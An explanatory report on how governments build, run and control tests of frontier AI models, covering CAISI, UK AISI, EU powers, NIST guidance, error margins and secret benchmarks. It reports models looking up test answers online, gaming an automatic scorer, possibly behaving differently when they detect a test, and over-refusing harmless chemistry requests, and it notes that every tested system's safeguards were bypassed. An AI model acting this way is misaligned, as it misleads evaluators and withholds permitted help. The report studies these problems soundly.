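# Government-built tests for frontier AI and who controls them

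## What a government AI test consists of and who runs one

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers, the companies that build the models, run these tests on their own products. Since November 2023, governments have run them too, in some cases before the public can use the model. Governments focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and mainly on abilities relevant to national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a chemical weapon.

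By May 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, studied more than 30 systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States a test can now put a model in a special category, and in the European Union it can lead to a fine or a demand to withdraw the model.

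### An example: hacking puzzles

Human hackers compete on "capture-the-flag" puzzles. Each puzzle is a piece of software with a weakness, and a competitor who exploits the weakness finds a secret string of characters, the flag, which proves that the break-in worked.

To test an AI model on the puzzles, an evaluator (whoever runs the test and reports the result) places it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it can do no damage. The evaluator gives the model a description of the puzzle and some tools, such as a command line and the programming language Python. The model issues a command, reads the output and issues another. When it submits a flag, a short program compares the string with the right one. The evaluator repeats this for every puzzle, usually several times, and reports the average success rate.

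A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK institute's hacking benchmark has 95 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The institute built the advanced puzzles with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, succeeded on 99% of attempts at the "practitioner" level and 71.4% at the "expert" level. Judging how worrying the expert score is requires knowing how the evaluator made and ran the test.

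A model may have seen a test's answers before taking it. Cybench, a public benchmark, consists of 40 puzzles from past competitions, and competitors have posted walkthroughs of many of them online. If those pages were in a model's training data, the model may be reproducing a memorized solution rather than working one out. This is called contamination, and it inflates scores. A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test. When CAISI searched its old test logs in 2025, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved Cybench puzzles this way three times and the earlier o3 once. Cutting the internet connection prevents look-ups during the test but doesn't fix contamination from training data.

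For that, the evaluator needs a held-out test, whose tasks developers never see (NIST, the US standards agency, prefers the word "sequestered"). CAISI keeps a partly private version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which the model must attack a server through a specific known flaw. Secrecy doesn't stop models from passing in unintended ways, and on this version CAISI found several that satisfied the automatic scorer without exploiting the flaw. In one task, the model was supposed to craft a request that would send the server into an endless loop. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success because it checked only whether the server was down.

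Scores can also be too low. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through the wording of the instructions, the tools and the computing budget, and it can matter as much as the model. On SWE-bench, a public set of software-repair tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and break up a task) raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, compared with the best model in a minimal set-up. An evaluator who skips this work may report that a model lacks an ability it has.

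Too much tuning causes the opposite error, because an evaluator can fit the instructions to the specific test questions. Evaluators usually guard against this by splitting the tasks. As a rule of thumb, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a handful of tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% held back for the final run.

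Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. A model that refuses to attempt a hacking puzzle scores zero on it, even if it could solve it, so developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts test the safeguards separately by trying to get round them and recording how much effort it takes. For certain kinds of malicious request, the UK AI Security Institute found a fortyfold difference in that effort between two models released six months apart. It found a way through the safeguards of every system it tested. A test of whether a model can do something is therefore poor evidence of whether it will refuse to do it for a customer.

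### Four jobs and the bodies that do them

"Government testing" covers at least four jobs: writing guidance on how to test, building the tests, running them on models, and acting on the results by restricting a model, fining its developer or deciding to do nothing. The guidance is binding only if a law or contract makes it so. One body may do several of these jobs, and private companies do some of them on a government's behalf.

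The company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, in autumn 2026 through such an arrangement with CAISI. The government chose chemistry, and Scale had experts write and review the questions, then tested about 30 models itself. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that analysing the findings and making policy had to remain the government's job. He also gave the standard reason why governments want their own tests, which is that models learn the widely distributed ones.

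In the United States the first three jobs fall mostly to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, founded in 1901. NIST has evaluated AI systems since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint matching. Its frontier work is done by a center that the Biden administration established in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, alongside a consortium of companies and universities whose history FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* covers. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but left its tasks largely unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published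 work still bears the initials CAISI. The center builds and runs tests, and it drafts guidance, including a document it introduced in January 2026 in CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It is uncertain how long the center will keep its present form. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

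The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the director this role.

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute, the first publicly backed body of its kind, in November 2023, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and told it to focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, not bias or free speech, as the government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. UK AISI's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding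 of the risks. It builds and runs tests, but others decide how to respond to the results.

The European Union's AI Office is the only body here with all four jobs. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), in force since 21 February 2024, charged it with developing benchmarks, helping to prepare guidance, and conducting evaluations. It also has legal powers behind its work, whereas the American and British testers work by agreement with developers. The provision of the EU's AI Act reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or have a model restricted, withdrawn or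 recalled. The Commission describes these powers as a fallback for when technical talks with the developer are not enough.

China's main contribution to the first job comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. The committee dates from April 2002, according to the UNIDIR database entry *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare TC260's voluntary risk framework with NIST's and expect China to turn such papers into binding standards much faster. They also judge that Chinese evaluation of frontier risks lags behind American practice. In spring 2026 the committee opened a working group on AI security with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Siemens.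 The group's first projects include two mandatory standards, one on humanlike chat services and one on AI agents, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of nine countries and the European Union. China is not a member. The Network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, its members adopted the current name and made the UK their coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network exchanges methods and publishes guidance, but has no authority over developers.

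### Seven points of control

People make choices at seven points between the first idea for a set of hacking puzzles and the announcement of a result, and each choice affects what the result means.

1. What the test measures. A model that is hopeless at hacking may be a capable chemist, so whoever picks the subject also limits what a pass can mean. The choice goes down to fine detail: a model may do well on isolated puzzles and get lost in a real company's network.

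2. Who holds the tasks. A developer that has the puzzles can train on them, by accident or on purpose. In a separate programme for scientific and video models, which it describes in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST keeps the test data on its own systems and has developers submit their models to it.

3. What access the tester gets. This covers whether the safeguards are on or off, how long the tester has before release, and whether it sees anything beyond the model's answers.

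4. How the test is run. The tester settles the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts, and so does most of the elicitation. It also reads the logs for cheating, or fails to.

5. How scores become a verdict. Take a puzzle that a model solves on one attempt in five. Averaged over ten attempts, it contributes 20% to the score. If the rule is that one success in ten attempts will do, the model passes with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are honest, and they describe the same model. Comparisons with people are just as sensitive: the experts who sat the UK institute's biology questions averaged 38%, so a model can do "better than experts" there while getting half the answers wrong.

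6. Where the threshold lies. The threshold is the result at which a model falls into a category that has consequences. Some cut-offs have a reason that outsiders can examine. The UK AI Security Institute grades the laboratory instructions that models write on a ten-point scale, treats anything below five as unworkable because an essential component is missing, and has tried out some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check the grading. The NSA's threshold for hacking is secret.

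7. Who may publish, and how much. NIST posts every score from its AITE programme and adds that a score is no endorsement. UK AISI's trends report gives mostly aggregate results and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, since a good test of weapons knowledge is itself a partial guide to the subject.

A developer, a government or a third party can control any of the seven, and control is often split within a single test. What a government test's result proves depends on who controlled each one. Suppose a developer announces that its new model failed nearly all the expert puzzles. If the developer chose the puzzles, ran them and decided what counted as failing, the announcement shows that a company with a product to sell looked for a problem in its own way and did not find one. If a government agency had kept the puzzles secret and run them with the safeguards off, the same failure would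 be better evidence about the model. But the public would have to rely on the agency's competence and its freedom to report bad news, perhaps without seeing either the puzzles or the logs. An independent laboratory might have no stake in the result but be able to test only what the developer lets it access.

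## How a standards body writes guidance on testing

Guidance on testing is meant to narrow the choices that evaluators make in running and scoring a test, or at least to have those choices recorded. The main American text is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI released as a draft on 30 January 2026. It is voluntary, and much of it covers routine matters such as keeping logs and labelling versions, but it matters because CAISI also advises the agency that buys AI for the federal government, and because testers in other countries have begun to build on it.

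### Who drafts and who comments

CAISI says the draft draws on its experience evaluating frontier models in partnership with leading American AI organisations, and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. The partnerships gave its staff rare experience, since few people outside the companies have tested a frontier model before release. But CAISI can test unreleased models only if developers agree, so much of the experience behind the draft comes from tests that developers accepted.

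The intended readers are technical staff at companies that build or use AI and at outside testing firms. CAISI accepted comments from anyone for 60 days, until 31 March 2026. It asked, among other things, which practices evaluators already follow and which are only emerging, what the draft got wrong or left out, and when another kind of test would work better. It also invited comments from people who read evaluation reports but don't run tests, such as procurement specialists.

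CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, although it warned that emails might be open to public disclosure. Outsiders can read only the comments that their senders posted. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have sent detailed objections or nothing at all. Readers will be able to see what changed in the final version, but they won't be able to see who asked for the changes. This secrecy doesn't seem to be a general rule at NIST, since submissions on its draft international standards, for example, become part of the public record.

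### Objectives, running and reporting

The first part of the draft covers what to measure. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), CAISI wants evaluators to begin by writing down the ability they mean to measure and how they will use the result. Evaluators call that ability the construct. Nobody can observe it directly, so the evaluator has to argue that success on the benchmark's tasks is a good sign of it.

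The evaluator picks a benchmark only after that, checking it for contamination among other things. Sometimes it is better not to use a benchmark at all. Automated benchmarks work best when the tasks are structured, checkable and stable over time, and they do worse when the task is subjective, keeps changing or involves a person. This is a serious limit for governments, because whether a chatbot would help an amateur make nerve gas depends partly on what the amateur does, which an automatic scorer can't reproduce.

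Part two covers the protocol, meaning every procedure from wording the questions to scoring the answers. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, lists the draft's four design principles: comparability, external validity (whether results carry over to real use), cost control, and performance optimization (NIST's phrase for elicitation).

Giving two models identical instructions makes them simpler to compare, but one model may do badly because the wording doesn't suit it. Tuning the instructions to each model brings the scores closer to what each can do, but part of any gap between them may then reflect who did the better tuning. A ministry choosing between two products for its staff might reasonably use the same wording for both. A tester looking for dangerous abilities should tune the instructions to each model, since a determined criminal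 would.

The rest of part two covers the number of attempts per question, the code, result tracking and the search for bugs. CAISI did this kind of work when it checked its old logs for looked-up answers.

In part three, on analysis and reporting, CAISI suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as averages. It lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did on each task, as an emerging practice. It also asks evaluators to qualify their claims. An evaluator might write "the model solved 70% of these 200 questions, with these tools and this budget" instead of "the model cannot help an attacker." Publishing transcripts conflicts with keeping test material secret, because a transcript usually reveals the task.

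### The margin around a score

That 70% needs a margin of error, which is harder to calculate than it looks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report NIST published that February as AI 800-3, addresses this problem. According to NIST's summary in *New Report*, evaluators often give a single accuracy figure without deciding which of two quantities they are estimating. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

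Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and an evaluator runs the model on each of them five times. The model always solves 120 questions, never solves 40, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 40. Its expected score is (120 + 20)/200, or 70%, both as an estimate of accuracy on these 200 questions and as an estimate of accuracy on the larger pool they were drawn from. The margin of error is about four times as wide for the larger pool.

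For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty is luck in the runs, and luck plays no part in the 160 questions that the model always or never solves. Write n for the number of questions, k for the number of runs per question and pᵢ for the model's chance of solving question i. The standard error, a measure of how far the score typically strays from the true value, is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k )

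Each of the 40 uncertain questions adds 0.5 × 0.5/5 = 0.05 to the sum, which comes to 2, and √2/200 is about 0.0071. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors: 1.4 percentage points either way. (In a real test the evaluator has to estimate pᵢ from the runs, and then divides by k − 1 rather than k to correct for it.)

For generalized accuracy the evaluator must also allow for luck in the questions, since another 200 from the same population might have been easier. The formula is

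SE = s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the per-question scores. Its square, the variance, is 0.17 here: 0.16 from real differences between questions and 0.01 from the luck that remains after five runs. So s is about 0.41, the standard error is about 0.029, and the 95% margin is 5.7 points.

Extra runs hardly narrow the margin for generalized accuracy. At 50 runs per question, the margin for benchmark accuracy falls to 0.4 points, but the margin for generalized accuracy falls only to 5.6. Halving the latter takes four times as many questions, which is expensive when chemists or hackers have to write them.

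The difference can determine whether a model is judged to be below a threshold. If a government set the threshold at 75%, this model would be clearly below it on the fixed set of questions, but the evaluator couldn't rule out that it is above the threshold on questions of that type. NIST reports the same pattern in real data, where some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators also commonly make the opposite mistake of applying s/√n to a fixed benchmark, which overstates the uncertainty, in this example fourfold.

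Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a tool that is well established in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form a GLMM gives the AI model an ability, a, and each question a difficulty, dᵢ, and ties them to the chance p of a right answer:

ln( p/(1 − p) ) = a − dᵢ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. An AI model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The analyst assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the results. The generalized accuracy is the average of p over the whole curve, instead of over the particular questions in the benchmark.

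The extra assumptions often give the evaluator a narrower margin of error and always give more detail. Keller and colleagues analysed the results of 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the models did worst on chemistry, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models. Other tests that sort tasks by human judgement, such as the UK institute's hacking puzzles with their "practitioner" and "expert" levels, may have the same problem.

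A GLMM also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. On the task about reading small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task about spotting invalid logic, they were less consistent on each question, but their performance varied less between questions.

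The narrower margin depends on the assumption that question difficulty follows a bell curve. If a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard questions with few in between, the GLMM's margin may be too narrow, although the method offers some ways to check. Neither kind of margin accounts for the possibility that the benchmark asks the wrong questions. Generalized accuracy covers only more questions like those in the benchmark, so a result from textbook chemistry questions applies only to other textbook chemistry questions.

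### What commenters found missing

The Princeton researchers complain that AI 800-2 concentrates on capability and neglects reliability. A model that always solves the same 140 questions on a test and always fails the other 60 scores 70%, and a model with a 70% chance of solving each question averages the same score. The owner of the consistent model can find out which tasks not to give it, but the erratic model may fail on any task.

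The Princeton comment draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, introduced technical faults and asked the models how confident they were. Many models coped well with technical faults such as server timeouts but did poorly when requests were reworded. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability barely improved. The researchers want CAISI to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and certainty. They also want CAISI to treat releasing transcripts as a precondition for judging safety. In one customer-service benchmark, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores would not have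 revealed.

The paper describes its findings as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. How much reliability matters also depends on the risk. A criminal who wants working attack code can run a model ten times and keep the one success, so for misuse the average, or even the best attempt, may be the right measure. But an agency that lets a model issue refunds has to deal with the results of every attempt. CAISI's emphasis on capability suits its security work better than it suits the buyers it also wants to reach.

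Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups made a different objection in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in part one, before any test runs, because an evaluator who never sets out to look for discrimination can follow every later step correctly and still miss it. The signatories asked CAISI to recommend two checks for systems in fields such as housing, lending and employment. The first is whether people of different races or other protected groups get different answers to identical requests, and the second is whether outcomes are unequal. The signatories also asked for advice on what to do when a test finds harm.

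CAISI could answer that AI 800-2 is about method and leaves the objective to the evaluator. The groups can fairly reply that developers tend to optimise for whatever evaluation frameworks include. NFHA's trial also showed that automatic scoring missed invented answers and faulty prompts, which people found when they read the raw data. The test relied on a second AI model as judge, and that model's supplier could withdraw it at any time.

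No final version of AI 800-2 seems to have appeared, so it is unknown whether CAISI accepted any of this. In July 2026, *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the January draft.

### Building on the draft

The Network's document names the draft AI 800-2 as the most notable text it builds on, repeats many of the draft's steps and refers readers to it for the details. According to AISI, the Network's members discussed areas of consensus and open questions in February and met again in Seoul in July. The document is for third-party evaluators that use existing benchmarks. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results.

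To handle the conflict between comparability and elicitation, the Network recommends always grading answers in the same way and letting the purpose of the test determine how far to standardise the instructions. It also acknowledges that automating a test pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. It asks evaluators to report when a model's output mentions that it is being tested, because a model that detects a test may behave differently. A model can detect a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such a remark doesn't show that it failed to detect the test.

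One piece of the Network's advice gives developers some influence over results that are supposed to be independent. A hosting company may serve a faulty or cut-down copy of a model, so the Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This will catch real faults, but evaluators will search hard for errors when their results disagree with the developer's and may not look when the results match.

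NIST has meanwhile moved on to kinds of testing that AI 800-2 leaves out. Its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft, AI 200-2, with comments open until 6 October. The draft covers test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for organisations that want to assess an AI system in their own setting. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with one-size-fits-all tests. An organisation works through four stages, which Corporate Compliance Insights lists as articulate and organize (settle its goals), define and construct (design a set of trials, or "events"), apply and measure (run them), and synthesize and interrogate (question what the data mean). A hospital and a bank would end up with different tests of the same model, which suits each of them but makes their results hard to compare.

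The centre opened comments on SP 2400-801 on 24 November 2026 and will close them on 22 February 2027. It announced the document in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it, for instance by giving one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine.

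In another project, aimed at formal standards, NIST has been writing "zero drafts" since March 2025. These are texts complete enough for a standards committee to take up. The agency chose two topics, testing and documentation. NIST (2025) took comments on an outline of the testing draft until 12 September of that year. Like AI 800-2, the outline starts from objectives. NIST adds that some things an organisation could test in theory are infeasible to test in practice.

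The documentation text is further along. According to *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), NIST will revise the text and submit it to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If INCITS/AI proposes the text and the international committee accepts it, the usual negotiations begin, and NIST expects to be "just one voice among many". Companies and other countries' delegates can therefore rewrite the government agency's first version.

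Industry most notably called for this standard, hoping it would reduce paperwork. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which leaves out the filters that screen a model's answers. A developer could therefore complete the template without describing some of its main safeguards. NIST says it has found no principled way to include some surrounding parts without having to document whole systems, for which good practice is less mature. It has asked reviewers to suggest a better boundary.

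### From advice to contract terms

Companies can ignore NIST's advice, but they will find it harder to ignore what the federal government wants as a customer. On 18 March 2026, two weeks before comments on AI 800-2 closed, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says that CAISI will help develop tests for USAi, a GSA platform where federal staff try out and use AI models. GSA's announcement says this work includes helping to select benchmarks and interpret the results. The two agencies will also write guidelines and checklists for the rest of the government.

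More than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026). GSA began charging for the service in October. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) explains that agencies are paying partly for GSA to handle buying and testing for them. A developer whose model does poorly in GSA's tests could lose many customers at once.

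GSA has also written testing into its contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that lets the government run automated assessments of a language model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The government may suspend use of the model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. The clause took effect on 19 October.

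Voluntary guidance can acquire force through procurement. CAISI develops methods, GSA tests models with CAISI's help, and the contract lets the government drop a product. But the announcements don't explicitly link GSA's tests to AI 800-2, and the phrase "other factors determined by the Government" could cover nearly anything. When FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* appeared in March, GSA had not answered questions about its scoring criteria or whether it would publish its assessments. The government could therefore reject a model based on a test that falls short of the reporting practices its own experts recommend.

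Comments on GSA's clause were public, so they also give a rare view of companies shaping the terms on which the government will judge them. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the final wording includes changes some industry groups had requested. Nvidia, the chipmaker, argued in the summer that obligations should follow the data rather than the model's authorship. In the October version, requirements pass down to subcontractors only if they handle government data. That version also mostly drops a phrase about "unbiased AI principles", to which several commenters had objected. But the government's power to suspend a model grew. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problem, and Will found no such limit in the new text.

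Outsiders cannot make that comparison for AI 800-2. There is no public evidence that developers skewed the draft in their favour, and there are good reasons to involve them. They know which settings make their models perform worse, and guidance written without them might lead to tests that understate what the models can do. Their interests are also not entirely aligned, since each developer gains if the guidance exposes a rival's inflated scores.

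The more likely problem is omission. CAISI has learned most about the tests that developers agreed to, and developers have little reason to suggest tests that would embarrass all of them. Guidance on method also leaves the most important choices to whoever runs the test. A developer can follow AI 800-2 fully while using a benchmark on which it expects to do well, as long as it documents the choice.

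## Secret test material: how it is made and kept

In its draft guidance, CAISI asks evaluators to check a benchmark for contamination before they use it. A government can avoid much of the problem by keeping test data that no developer has seen. But outsiders then can't check the tasks for mistakes, and even a secret test becomes less useful with repeated use.

### Why a government would hold test data

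Public test questions often end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they examined. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that test scores are inflated more when more material has leaked and when the model is larger. Contamination may therefore inflate scores most for the largest models, which are usually the ones governments want to test.

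Developers have the same trouble with tests they write themselves. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, which the company built from 117 published papers and patents in medicinal chemistry. Its best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned 84.5% of the available credit on the 99 problems. But OpenAI can't rule out that its models had already seen the sources, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026). Unpublished data would avoid this problem. GPT-6 Astra's results give some evidence against wholesale memorization. It earned 95.4% of the credit for rebuilding molecular structures but only about half for predicting numerical properties, even though many of those numbers were in the papers.

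Using recent material is a cheaper defence. In Scale AI's *SciPredict*, models forecast the results of experiments from papers that all first appeared online after 31 March 2025. This protects the test only until developers train on newer text, which the developers of late 2026's models have very probably done.

Governments have two further reasons to hold data. Some material, such as questions about weapons or records from an agency's own work, is too sensitive to publish. A government can also act as a neutral host that runs rival companies' models on the same tasks and scores them by the same rule, which no company would trust a competitor to do.

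### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST (2026) gives all three reasons in the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched in late July 2026. The agency's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme, and participation is voluntary. A test has four steps.

1. A data provider submits a dataset that others can't get at, together with a task to perform on it. In the early phases NIST chooses among the offers by how easily it can add the test and how much impact it expects.

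2. A model provider signs a participation agreement and submits a model that works with NIST's software interface.

3. NIST puts the model in a queue, first come, first served, and runs it on the sealed data.

4. NIST publishes the score with its margin of error, the names of the model and dataset, and the organisation that submitted the model.

The data provider learns how leading models do on its problem without building a testing operation, and the model provider learns how its product compares with others. NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US label for government material that is sensitive but not secret.

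The first three tasks all involve reading images. The first concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. The model receives part of a chart of a device's electrical response and must give the probability that it shows two dots, one dot or none. In the second task, the model receives a picture of a small region of a human genome with a list of variants, and must determine whether all of them were identified correctly. In the third, it receives three frames from a video and must determine whether they contain evidence of a public safety event. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials for the first test, 10,000 for the second and 3,000 for the third.

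None of these tasks measures a dangerous ability, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described AITE as "focused on AI model safety analysis". A model's skill at reading quantum-dot charts does not show whether it could help someone attack a power station. NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* had scores for only one entry, an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025 listed as "Example Model 1". No commercial developer's results seem to have appeared since. On the genome task, NIST averages two error rates, the share of correct lists that the model rejects and the share of faulty lists that it accepts. The example's error rate was 56.1% (95% interval 54.9% to 57.2%), worse than the 50% that would result from tossing a coin or answering "yes" every time.

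Its mean squared error on the quantum-dot task was 0.27, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.30. If NIST averages over the three probabilities, as the name of the measure suggests, a model that always assigned one-third to each would have an error of at most 0.22. The public safety score, 0.0688, combines misses and false alarms with unequal weights. NIST doesn't print those weights beside the score, so the score means little on its own.

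An error rate reliably above 50% is odd, because random guessing would give about 50%. The model may have systematically misread the pictures or misunderstood the instructions, or some of the labels may be wrong. Because the dataset is not public, only NIST and whoever supplied the data can open the files and find out.

The road map has four phases. In the first, NIST will accept "a very limited number" of additional tests and models. It will accept a small number in the second phase and a large number in the third, and will keep adding more in the fourth. NIST gives no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. It eventually wants hundreds of tests, full automation and enough security to hold the government's own controlled data.

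Closed models may be the hardest to attract. Anyone can download and submit an open model, but the owner of a closed one would have to trust NIST with its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains why owners hesitate: the most advanced commercial models already cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and companies and governments increasingly treat the theft of weights as a national security risk. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model to keep a benchmark secret.

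### DualChem and the company that built it

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released on 28 October 2026, comes much closer to testing a dangerous ability. Its 600 questions cover molecular design, synthesis procedures and the handling of chemical information, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked the experts' work. The questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could produce a useful material or a harmful one, whereas older tests mostly used openly harmful requests.

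The models that Scale tested generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, FedScoop reported. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of danger, since a model that scores 67% is also more useful to chemists doing legitimate work. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said one aim was to find out how much a novice could gain from a model. That would require an uplift study, because a set of questions can't measure it.

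Sehwag's team expected models to refuse most often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. The models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a risk of misuse, it usually answered anyway.

Outsiders can't inspect the questions behind this finding, but they can compare it with results from other tests. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory chemistry, includes a separate test of refusals. Many models in that test either refused a wide range of harmless requests or answered requests about controlled substances. Their behaviour also changed with how the question represented the molecule. The agreement between the two tests makes it less likely that DualChem's result comes from peculiar questions. It doesn't confirm the experts' severity ratings, which other chemists might disagree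 with.

Scale is an unusual choice to build the tests because it also works for the companies whose models it tests. ExecutiveBiz's *Scale AI, USAI Safety Institute Partner to Advance AI Model Evaluation* describes Scale as a seller of labelled data for training AI. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025.

There is no public evidence that DualChem has leaked or that Scale favoured a customer. But if Scale hires the same chemists to write test questions and training examples, the two may resemble each other. A customer's model would then have trained on material similar to the test, even though nobody shared the file or broke a rule. Scale also has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing its customers, and perhaps another to find weaknesses that more training data would fix. A government could reduce these risks by asking who wrote the questions,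 what else they wrote and who at Scale can open the file. It could also keep the final selection of questions secret from the contractor.

In its proposal for national security testing, Scale AI supports this division of labour. Outside evaluators, which it calls "the backbone", would build the benchmarks and run the tests, and government would interpret the results. This makes some sense, because a government centre can't employ specialists in every field. But an agency that receives only findings may not be able to tell a good test from a bad one, and if several governments rely on the same firm, they may all miss the same problems. Scale AI (2025) announced a similar partnership with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025.

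### How a secret test wears out

Most outside evaluators test a closed model by sending questions to its developer's servers, so the developer receives every question in readable form. It may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't check, and Trask and colleagues point out that questions could end up in later training by accident. The developer doesn't need the answer key, since it can pay experts to write one.

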